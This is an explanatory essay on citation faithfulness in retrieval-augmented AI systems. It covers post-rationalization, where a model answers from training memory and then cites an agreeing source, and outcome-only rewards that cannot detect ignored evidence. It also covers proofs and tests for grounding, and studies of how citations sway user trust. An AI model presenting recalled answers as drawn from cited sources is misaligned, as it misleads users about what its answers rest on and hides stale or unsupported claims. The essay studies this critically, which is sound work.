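# Do Retrieval-Augmented AI Systems Use the Evidence They Cite? Why Accuracy Is Not Enough and How Grounding Can Be Tested

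## How retrieval-augmented systems answer questions and cite sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question, and a large language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's "parametric memory", the information stored in its weights during training, with a "non-parametric memory", a collection of documents outside the model. People can inspect the collection, correct it, and replace it when the world changes, none of which is easy to do with weights.

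Many of these systems also cite their documents, usually with bracketed numbers after the claims. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that retrieval alone does not produce citations, so developers have to add this feature. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for text with citations. Research then grew quickly, with 28 of the surveyed papers dating from 2023 and 96 from 2024. A citation lets a reader check a claim against a source. It also appears to show where the claim came from, but the system may not have drawn the claim from that source.

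### A single search

The simplest design searches once. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the example question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The answer is McComb, Mississippi, the birthplace of Britney Spears.

The search component, called a retriever, scores the passages in a collection against the question and returns the best few. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia pages into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and put the page title in front of each. They used BM25, a formula that scores shared words, to select 30 chunks per question, then reordered them with a neural model called ColBERT v2 and gave the top five to the language model. Jin and colleagues instead use E5, a retriever that compares numerical representations of meaning,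 and give the language model three passages.

Software then combines an instruction, the numbered passages and the question into a prompt, and the model continues this text one token at a time. It generates citation markers in the same way as the words around them. After writing "Mississippi", for example, the model may produce a full stop or the opening bracket of a citation, depending on which its computation favours.

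A search for the perfume would probably rank its Wikipedia article first. The extract that Jin and colleagues print from that article names Britney Spears and lists the scent's notes, but does not mention her birthplace. If the other retrieved passages do not mention it either, the model can decline to answer, guess, or use what it learned in training and write "McComb, Mississippi [1]". That last answer would be correct, but the cited passage about the perfume would not support it.

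### A search agent

A search agent issues several queries in turn, choosing each one based on what it has read so far. In Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained, the model writes some reasoning and then a query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the surrounding software pauses the generation, runs the query, and inserts the results into the text between another pair of markers. The model then continues writing with the results as part of its input. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches its action limit. The full log of reasoning, queries, documents and answer is the agent's trajectory.

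The agent searched three times to answer the perfume question. It first searched for the fragrance and got the article naming Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and got a passage from her biography that mentions McComb, Mississippi. Finally, it searched for McComb, got the town's article, and gave the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as self-verification, since the agent already had everything it needed to answer the question after the second.

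They gave the same question to a sibling model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The sibling named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston". This comparison does not establish that the agent got its answer from the documents, because the sibling went wrong at the singer's name. A model already given the name Spears might have produced McComb without the biography.

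### Two possible origins for one answer

A retrieval-augmented system can answer from its documents, from parametric knowledge (what the model learned in training and can state without any document), or from a mixture, as in the imagined single-search answer above. How much the model can answer from parametric knowledge depends on the questions. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without documents and counted answers that matched the reference exactly. It scored 40.8% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 3.1% on Musique, whose questions take several steps. Adding a single search raised the scores to 58.5% and 5.8%. On TriviaQA, up to 70% of the questions the retrieval system answered correctly could be ones the model also answered correctly without documents, but the averages do not show the actual overlap.

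The wording of an answer also does not reveal whether it came from the retrieved documents or the model's training data. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, point out that a model can write identical text in both cases. They imagine a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training data, then attaches a document that happens to agree.

### How citations get into the text

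Three methods are common, and they differ in what the system has to go on when it chooses a source.

In generate-then-retrieve systems, the model answers without documents, and a search then finds sources for the answer. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes an early version that combines the question and answer into one query and retrieves matching passages. These passages cannot have influenced the answer, because it was written before the search. The search also favours passages that agree with the answer, because the answer is part of the query. If the answer is "Houston", for example, the search will tend to return passages about Houston.

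Other systems retrieve documents before answering but add citations afterward. The model reads the documents and writes an answer without citation markers, then a second, independent retrieval step finds sources for it. The documents may well have influenced the answer, but the citation step uses only the finished text. It would therefore select the same passage for a given sentence whether the model copied that sentence from the documents or generated it from what it learned in training.

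Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of after-the-fact citation unfaithful to the model by design. That is a little strong when the model read documents before answering, because the later search may by chance find one that shaped the answer. Readers couldn't tell from the citation that this had happened.

With inline citation, the model writes the markers along with the claims while the documents are in its input. Of the three methods, only this one allows the process that produces the answer to determine the citation as well. Wallat and colleagues think that such citations may reflect what the model did, but this isn't guaranteed. A prompt can request such citations. For example, van Dort and Heuss instruct the model to cite only information from the document and, when the document is irrelevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a marker, but nothing enforces the instruction. Wallat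 and colleagues studied Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere. It follows a template in which it predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. Even with inline citation, then, this model writes an answer before it writes any markers. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found markers on 89 to 100% of the claims that they traced to memory, close to the rate for claims taken from passages.

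An inline citation does not show whether the system produced it while writing the answer or added it afterwards. Schreieder and colleagues found inline citations in 62% of studies, which may include both kinds. Their survey also classifies systems by when they retrieve evidence. Of the 126 approaches that use outside documents, 58% retrieve them before writing, 18% afterwards, and 4% during writing, while 20% use documents that the user supplies. The 58% includes both systems that cite as they write and systems that add citations later.

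*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing an answer with adding citations afterwards, mostly on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It recommends adding them afterwards for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and law. On ALCE, the paper's advanced after-the-fact method included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its inline counterpart, and also scored higher on citation correctness (42% against 21%). On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, inline citation was more often correct (94% against 75%) but less complete (27% against 74%). The recommendation is reasonable for readers who want a source to check a claim against, but none of these measures tests whether a source influenced the answer, so it doesn't help readers who want to know where the claim came from.

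### Correct answers, correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues use a small example to distinguish the terms. A system receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. The system answers, "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1, 2]".

An answer is correct if its statement is true, as it is here, while a citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Document 1 supports it, but document 2 mentions Berlin without supporting the statement. A wrong answer can also have a correct citation if the model repeats a falsehood from the document it cites.

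A citation is faithful, and not just correct, if the document supports the statement and also causally contributed to it. ("Causal" here refers to the effect of documents on answers; *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for retrieval over graphs of causes and effects.) If the model took "Berlin" from document 1, the citation of document 1 is faithful. If the model knew "Berlin" from training and cited document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the output is the same. A citation is also unfaithful if the document influenced the answer but does not contain the claim.

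In post-rationalization, a system produces an answer first and then attaches a source that appears to fit. Wallat and colleagues suspect that the system often chooses the source by shallow word matching, which would explain the stray citation of document 2, which contains the word "Berlin". A post-rationalized citation can be correct or incorrect, and the correct ones are harder to catch.

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Some earlier ones use "answer faithfulness" to mean how well a document supports a statement, which is citation correctness in the terms above. A high faithfulness score in such a paper may mean only that the answers agree with the documents.

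### Rewarding the final answer

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many complete attempts at a task, a rule scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. An outcome-only reward scores only the end result. Search-R1 uses the reward $r = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$, where EM (exact match) is 1 if the agent's final answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a common variant, $R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$, in which the first term checks that the markers and search calls are well formed and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of that check. Neither formula measures how the model used the passages. On the perfume question, an attempt that took McComb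 from the biography would earn the same reward as one that ran the same searches, ignored the results and recalled McComb from training.

Such a reward does favour reading when the model's memory fails, because the agent then has no other dependable way to score. Across seven question sets, the Search-R1 model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1% exact matches, against 27.6% for its counterpart trained without search. That gap is hard to explain unless the documents supplied many of the answers, but it is harder to identify which ones. Ma and colleagues contrast retrieval with tools that run code or do arithmetic, whose output goes straight into the answer and whose failures are usually visible. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the model's own reasoning, so an agent can ignore it without any outward sign. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains from final outcomes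 and gives the model no examples of reasoning steps to imitate. According to *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), the papers that introduced Search-R1, ReSearch and a third agent, R-Search, report the quality of the answers but not how many citations are faithful.

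## Why a correct answer does not show that the evidence was used

A grader could read an agent's entire trajectory instead of checking only its final answer, as an exact-match reward does. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that even this grader could not determine where the answer came from. Their agents analyse biological data files and have no search tool, but the proof does not depend on this and applies equally to retrieved documents.

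### The proposition and its proof

Zhang and Li write $E$ for the evidence the agent receives, $\tau$ for its trajectory, $a$ for its answer and $c^\star$ for the benchmark's reference answer. An intervention $T$ deliberately changes the evidence but not the question. Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it stays the same when the intervention leaves its support intact, changes or comes with a warning when the intervention removes that support, and switches when the changed evidence supports a different answer.

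Their Proposition 1 is that, for any trajectory and answer observed on $E$, two agents exist that produce exactly that trajectory and answer on $E$ but respond differently to some intervention. A grader who sees only this one run therefore cannot tell whether the answer is grounded, whatever score $M(\tau, a, c^\star)$ they compute. The proof constructs the two agents, and readers can follow it using only the question about Germany's capital.

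1. Take any run. Here, an agent retrieves a document that names Berlin as the capital, reasons about it and answers "Berlin".
2. Define an agent $\pi$ that does exactly this when the document names Berlin. If someone edits the document to name Bonn, $\pi$ answers "Bonn".
3. Define a second agent $\tilde{\pi}$ that matches $\pi$ action for action when the document names Berlin. If someone makes the same edit, $\tilde{\pi}$ still answers "Berlin".
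4. Run both agents on the unedited document. They produce the same trajectory and the same answer, so the evaluator receives identical inputs and must return the same score for both.
5. Only $\pi$ follows the edit. Whatever the evaluator concludes about grounding, it is wrong about one of the two agents.

Reading the agent's reasoning does not show whether the agent used the evidence, because the reasoning is part of $\tau$. If $\pi$ writes "according to document 1, the capital is Berlin", so does $\tilde{\pi}$.

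### How far the proof reaches

The proposition is stated for "any observed trajectory", but it has an exception. The two agents can behave differently only if the run includes something that the edit would change. An agent that answers without searching or opening a document has the same input whatever the documents contain, so its answer cannot depend on them. A log can therefore sometimes rule out grounding, but it cannot establish it.

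The proof also shows only that an ungrounded agent could have produced a given run, not how often real ones do. The ungrounded agent could be a lookup table written to make the point. The possibility deserves attention in language models because they remember many answers, and because in Zhang and Li's experiments, fewer than half of the Claude agents' correct answers passed both the test that withdrew the evidence and the test that reversed it.

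An evaluator with information from outside the run can do better. Suppose a document contains a random twelve-digit tracking number that a courier generated yesterday, and the agent reports it correctly. In principle, the number could already be in the agent's weights, but anyone who knows that training ended months ago can dismiss that possibility, and the odds of a lucky guess are one in a trillion. Closed-book scores, which record what a model answers without documents, provide weaker information of the same kind. The model's weights are also outside the run, and someone who fully understood them would know how the model responds to other inputs.

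The same construction also applies to tests that change the evidence. If a tester changes Berlin to Bonn and the agent changes its answer to match, two possible agents could still give the same answers on both versions but different answers when the document names Munich. No finite set of edits removes this problem, but each edit rules out every candidate agent that would have ignored it, which no amount of grading on the original run can do. Extending the result to other edits requires the ordinary assumption that the agent treats similar cases alike, which is easier to defend if the tester samples edits from the kinds of change the system will meet in use.

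### Two systems with the same score

In a hypothetical example, two systems each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and give a citation every time. One takes its answers from the documents, and the other recalls them from training. The documents for 150 of the questions then change, and so do the correct answers. The first system finds the new answers at its usual rate and stays at 90%. The second had answered 135 of those questions correctly and now gets all 150 wrong, so its score falls from 900 correct answers to 765, or 76.5%.

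The table adds two other things that could happen to the same 150 sources. The reading system is assumed to decline to answer when it has no source, and a refusal does not count as correct.

| Sources for the 150 questions | System that reads | System that recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 90% |
| Updated, with new right answers | 90% | 76.5% |
| Missing | 76.5%, with 150 refusals | 90%, with no warning |
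| Corrupted with errors | 76.5% | 90% |

Real systems probably recall some answers and read others. If a system recalls on a share $r$ of the questions and reads on the rest, and the updated questions are typical, its score after the update is $90 - 13.5r$ percent. With $r = 0.5$ that is 83.25%. Smaller updates are easy to miss in an average. If only 15 sources changed, a system that only recalls would lose 1.35 points, not much more than the chance variation in a score on 1,000 questions. A tester who scored the changed questions separately would see the difference, because that system would get none of them right.

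### What people lose without grounding

The second row of the table concerns correction, which is part of the appeal of retrieval. If an operator updates the 150 documents, the recalling system's answers don't change. Its citations might then point to pages that contradict its claims, which a careful reader could catch. But a system that searches for sources after answering might instead find an outdated copy that still agrees with the answer.

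An ungrounded citation also makes an answer harder to audit. A reader who finds the claim in the cited source has learned something about the claim, even if the system didn't use that source. But she cannot assess what the answer was based on. If the cited study is small or old, a grounded answer has the same weakness, whereas an answer recalled from training may rest on something better or worse that she cannot inspect. Wallat and colleagues think this matters most in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and checking a claim against its source can require expertise.

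A source that agrees with an answer is also weaker evidence for it when the system picked the source because it agreed. An agreeing source supports an answer only to the extent that such a source would be harder to find if the answer were false. The web is so large and varied that a search for pages that match a false claim will often succeed.

The third loss is the warning that sources are missing. When they are, the reading system declines to answer 150 questions. The recalling system answers all of them, gets 15 wrong, and gives no sign that these answers have less support than its others. It also scores higher, so a developer who chooses by accuracy alone would pick the system that gives no warning.

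### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to state what is wrong with a user's trust in such a system. In its account, people trust an AI model to keep a particular "contract", a stated or implied behaviour such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A person trusts the model if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it really can keep it.

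Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. We can again test this by intervening on the model's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether the trust changes too. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded teams tend to produce both. But this user would trust the model just as much after someone had damaged it, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

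A cited answer involves two contracts, one that the answer is correct and another that it rests on the cited source. We can test a user's trust in the second by replacing a system that reads the source with one that answers from memory, on a question where memory and the document agree. Both systems can display the same answer and citation, so a user who sees only the screen has no reason to trust the replacement less. If she believes that the system used the source on the basis of one displayed answer alone, her belief is unwarranted by this definition, even if it is true. This is what Proposition 1 means for the user. She can better judge whether the first contract holds, because she can check the claim elsewhere or look at the system's track record.

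### Whether citations raise trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), the largest experiment to vary the quality of references, found that citations do affect people's trust. Li and Aral showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Some participants saw answers without references, while others saw references that the researchers had randomly made either valid or invalid (hallucinated, broken or wrong). This comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, with the quality of the references as the variable. References raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and their validity made no difference to the increase. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions (on inflation, police oversight, and jobs replaced by AI) but not for the other six, which included vaccines and gun control.

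Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate each answer's trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and the citations were either search results for the answer or links taken at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, and five citations did no better than one. According to the abstract, the increase held even for random citations, but the detailed results show that participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. When they had checked a random citation by hovering over it to see the address, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference small enough to be chance. Bad citations may therefore gain trust mainly when people don't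 check them, and participants checked citations on only 9.77% of the answers that had any.

Even the valid citations in this experiment contributed nothing to the answers, because the software got each answer from ChatGPT first and then sent it to a search engine to find matching pages. So the trust that participants gained from these citations could not have been a response to the system's use of sources.

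Other experiments found weaker effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, in some cases with icons for its sources. The icons did not raise trust significantly compared with showing no indicator. Participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5 respectively. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, their ratings depended mainly on that, and the small differences between indicators disappeared. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four citation designs with a version without sources and also found limited effects on credibility, although a design that kept the sources in a sidebar made participants agree more with the claims they read.

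These weak results may partly reflect the set-up, since a screenshot gives people little reason to use the sources. People may also overstate how much they check. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% reported verifying answers at least some of the time. That figure is hard to compare directly with the share of answers Ding's participants checked, but it suggests that people check more diligently than those participants did.

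In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers to their own question. They then fitted a model that predicts the winner from the differences between the answers. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. These figures come from roughly 800 conversations in which a language model judged whether the citations supported the claims. Miroyan and colleagues stress that they are correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons.

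Experts seem less easily impressed by citations. *SciArena* (2025) ran a similar comparison with researchers judging answers to scientific questions, and found that they preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8. These judges knew their fields and had access to the cited papers, so readers with the time and knowledge to inspect a source will probably give less credit to a bad one. But inspection would not reveal that a source supporting the claim had played no part in the answer, and none of these studies tested whether people can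 detect this.

### The case for trusting a reliable system anyway

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that it matters. If a system is right 90% of the time on the questions a person asks, she has good reason to believe its next answer, however it gets there. People often trust each other this way. Few patients would refuse advice from a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses just because she answered from memory. Jacovi and colleagues compare such a doctor with one who cites respectable studies. They say trust in either can be warranted, and call trust based on a record "extrinsic" and trust based on visible reasoning "intrinsic".

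Prior knowledge can also be more accurate than the documents. In the last row of the table, the recalling system stays at 90% while the reading system repeats the errors in its corrupted sources. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. They also argue that their measure of grounded accuracy does not penalise prior knowledge, since it tests only whether the answer still responds to the evidence. This is true for an agent that knows the answer but would change it if the evidence changed. But an agent that keeps a well-founded belief when the data contradict it loses credit, even if it explains why, so the measure penalises some sensible uses of prior knowledge.

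The objection holds for trust in the answer, but as Jacovi and colleagues point out, a record warrants trust only if the questions in the evaluation resemble the ones that will come up later. Both systems in the invented example had the same record, but after the update only one still performed as that record suggested. Someone who relies on a system that answers from memory therefore needs to keep testing it on current questions, particularly ones whose answers have recently changed.

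A record of correct answers does not show that a system's answers came from the sources it cites. The system that answers from memory could be right 90% of the time without a single faithful citation, just as a doctor's good diagnoses don't show that she has read the studies she cites. Her patients may not mind that she hasn't read a study if she offers it only as further reading. A system could likewise present its citations only as places to check a claim, without suggesting that its answer came from them. The second contract would then not exist, so the system could answer from memory without breaking a promise.

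The objection is therefore strongest for stable facts that a user can check, such as the capital of Germany. It is much weaker when the user believes the answer because of the source's authority. An employee who asks how many days of leave her company allows wants the figure in the current policy. A system that answers from a stored version of last year's policy may give her the right number and cite the right page, but she will have no warning when a policy change makes that number wrong.

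## What using evidence would require

To test whether a system used a source, a tester first has to decide what would count as using it. Besides support for the statement and a causal impact on it, Wallat and colleagues require that the document behind a faithful citation be among those the system retrieved as context. This excludes sources that a generate-then-retrieve system finds after answering. A reader or a trained classifier can check for support. Causal impact is the hard part, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and that a single sufficient test is difficult to formulate. They suggest looking for necessary conditions instead, and give two:

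- If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or change how it arrives at the old one, for example by using another document or its memory.
- If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

It is hard to show that a system fails the condition about altered information. Suppose a tester changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the cited document and the system still answers "Berlin". The system may never have used the document, or it may have used the original and fallen back on memory after the change. The condition allows that fallback, so an unchanged answer shows a failure only if the tester can also show that the process producing it stayed the same.

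A tester can check the condition about irrelevant documents from outputs alone, and Wallat and colleagues do so by planting statements in other documents. But a citation can be faithful without meeting this condition. A model might take its answer from document 1 and cite it, then, given a longer input, reach the same answer another way and cite something else. The first citation would still be faithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the insertions leave the model's internal process unchanged.

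### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations of a model's predictions, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached those predictions. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. By the same argument, a reader who finds a citation convincing has judged only its plausibility.

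DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offer two measures that do not rely on human approval. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked "rationales", the snippets of text that support an answer. A model also picks out its own rationale $r$ from the input $x$. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j,$$

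which is the fall in that probability when the tester deletes the rationale. A large fall means that the model needed it. The other measure, sufficiency, concerns whether the rationale contains enough to reach the answer, and a tester can measure it by giving the model the rationale and nothing else.

Both measures also work for citations if the cited passage is treated as the rationale. Suppose a model answers a question about a company's leave policy and gives "28 days" a probability of 0.90 with all five retrieved passages, 0.05 without the cited one, and 0.88 with only the cited one. The cited passage is then nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for the answer. For the capital of Germany, the same model might give "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 in all three cases. The cited passage then has a comprehensiveness of 0. It still looks sufficient, but so would an unrelated passage, because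 the model gives "Berlin" 0.99 with no passages at all. A sufficiency score therefore means little without a closed-book score to compare it with.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify, but do not endorse, an assumption behind such deletion tests that different parts of the input contribute independently. They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since a critic can find a counterexample to almost any method of explanation. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A developer following this advice might report that a system's citations are mostly faithful on questions about current policy and mostly unfaithful on questions of general knowledge, which would help users more than a single verdict.

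### When several sources are each enough

The independence assumption fails under overdetermination, when two or more sources are each enough to produce the answer. Suppose the model's memory ($M$) and two retrieved documents ($D_1$ and $D_2$) each contain the fact that Berlin is the capital. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the system answers "Berlin" when only the sources in $S$ are available, and 0 otherwise. Then $v$ is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the other seven sets.

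Leave-one-out testing removes each source in turn. For document 1 the effect is

$$v(\{M, D_1, D_2\}) - v(\{M, D_2\}) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

and the effects for memory and document 2 are also 0. The three effects add up to 0, although the system could not have answered without any of the sources.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this result. It adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. Here only the first source added changes $v$.

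| Order of arrival | $M$ adds | $D_1$ adds | $D_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M, D_1, D_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $M, D_2, D_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $D_1, M, D_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $D_1, D_2, M$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $D_2, M, D_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $D_2, D_1, M$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The credits now add up to 1, but they depend on which sources the tester includes. The tester can easily delete a document, but not a fact from the model's weights. If the model's memory stays available throughout, $v$ is already 1 before the tester adds any document, and both documents get a Shapley value of 0.

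Neither method reveals where the system got its answer. Three programs could each check the sources one at a time and stop at the first that names the capital, with one starting from memory, another from document 1, and another from document 2. All three answer "Berlin" whenever at least one source is available, so they have the same $v$ for all eight sets. Any score computed from $v$ is therefore the same for all three, even though only one took its answer from document 1. A Shapley value of 1/3 for document 1 does not mean that the model drew a third of its answer from that document.

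This kind of redundancy also appears in experiments. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed passages from the input of Qwen-3 8B, an open model, on 51 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. For seven questions (13.7%), removing either of two supporting passages left the answer unchanged, but removing both made the model fail. One of these questions asked for a book series. The model named the right series when it had either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*, and a different series when it had neither. Leave-one-out testing would have given neither article any credit. Jain and Vedam call this pattern "complementary", but it indicates redundancy, since the model would have needed both passages if they had complemented each other.

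### Which source produced the answer

The program that starts with memory is an example of preemption, in which one potential cause produces the effect and stops another from doing so. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, causes the bottle to shatter, but the bottle would have shattered even if she hadn't thrown.

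Halpern and Pearl represent such situations as variables connected by equations. In their account, an event is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some hypothetical setting of other variables, changing the event would change the outcome. This setting must not interfere with the process that was really at work. If the event happens as it did, the outcome must still occur under the setting, even when variables on the route between them return to their actual values.
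3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, "lighting a match and sneezing" would count as the cause of a fire.

Their example of overdetermination is two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the forest down. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first match, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, the second match is also a cause, and memory and both documents would all be causes of the answer "Berlin" if all three contributed to it.

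Preemption requires variables for the routes as well as the sources. Take a program that checks memory ($M$) first and then a single document ($D$). Let $U_M$ be 1 if it takes the answer from memory, $U_D$ be 1 if it takes the answer from the document, and $A$ be 1 if it answers "Berlin":

$$U_M = M, \qquad U_D = D \wedge \neg U_M, \qquad A = U_M \vee U_D.$$

Both sources contain the answer, so $M$ and $D$ are 1, $U_M$ is 1 and $U_D$ is 0. Memory is an actual cause, because the answer would depend on it if the document were missing. The document is not a cause, because it fails condition 2. If memory were empty, the answer would depend on the document, but when we return $U_D$ to its actual value of 0 in that case, the answer disappears even though the document is present.

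Without $U_M$ and $U_D$, the equation becomes $A = M \vee D$, which doesn't distinguish the two sources. Halpern and Pearl conclude that showing which of two potential causes operated requires a variable whose value depends on which one did. In a murder trial with two shooters, that variable might be which side the bullet entered from.

To tell whether an answer came from the retrieved document or the model's memory, a tester can look inside the model for a variable that distinguishes the two sources, or create one by making the sources disagree. If the document gives Germany's capital as Bonn and the model's memory contains Berlin, the output shows which source prevailed. It does not quite show which source produced the original answer, when both sources gave Berlin, because the model might use memory when they agree and the document when they conflict.

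Philosophers and computer scientists also disagree about the definition of a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a later version by Halpern, which allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Because both arsonists dropped a match, neither match alone is a cause under this version, but the two together are. Likewise, document 1 would be only part of a joint cause of "Berlin". Whether its citation meets Wallat and colleagues' causal requirement therefore depends on the definition, although neither version counts a preempted document as a cause. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Dyrkolbotn argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle based on an ordinary understanding of preemption and overdetermination.

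Language models may not have separate routes, as the program does. Memory and a passage could both raise the score of the same word at the same time. We could then ask how much each contributed, but not which one produced the answer. This is another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### Influence without using the content

A passage can change an answer through its position, length or wording, even if the model does not use what the passage states. Jain and Vedam tested a simple case by giving Qwen-3 8B a second copy of a passage it already had. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the share of correct answers stayed at 58.5%, but the model's behaviour changed slightly. A combined measure of changes in the answer, the stated confidence and the passages the model reported using was 0.074 out of 1, compared with 0.632 when they removed the passage. The model's reported use of evidence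 changed wherever they inserted the copy, though by different amounts depending on the position. On one question, about the musical acts Badly Drawn Boy and Wolf Alice, the model gave the same correct answer but lowered its confidence from 0.9 to 0.5.

An influence of this kind could meet all of Wallat and colleagues' requirements. For example, a model might be given a document in German that names Berlin as the capital, and answer "Berlin" only because German text makes that word more likely. The document was in the model's input, supports the answer and changed it, but a German document about gardening would have had the same effect.

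To rule this out, a tester needs two kinds of edit. One changes the claim but keeps the passage's length, position and style, and the other changes those features but keeps the claim. If both kinds change the answer equally often, the tester has no evidence that the model used the claim. Because a model can also answer the same input differently on two runs, Zhang and Li compare an agent's stability under harmless edits with its agreement between two runs on unmodified data.

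### Having evidence and basing an answer on it

Epistemologists draw a similar distinction for human beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which a person holds it. Someone can have a good reason for a belief and still hold it for a bad one. *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* (McCain, 2011) uses the standard terms "propositional justification" for having good reasons and "doxastic justification" for believing on the basis of them. A correct citation resembles propositional justification because the system has good evidence for its answer. A faithful citation also requires a relation like basing between the evidence and the answer. This comparison concerns only what caused the answer, so it does not depend on whether language models have beliefs.

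The most common accounts of basing are causal, and they have trouble with influences like that of the German document. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, becoming rattled and spilling hot tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Blake-Turner notes that causal theories remain popular despite this problem, and that some defenders now appeal to dispositions to solve it.

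McCain also considers a case of overdetermination, in which Sally has good reasons for a belief but also badly wants it to be true, and either her reasons or her wishful thinking would be enough to make her believe it. McCain holds that she bases the belief on her reasons, because they contribute to it and would be enough without the wish. If a system's memory plays the same role as Sally's wish, the system can base its answer on a document even when removing the document would not change the answer.

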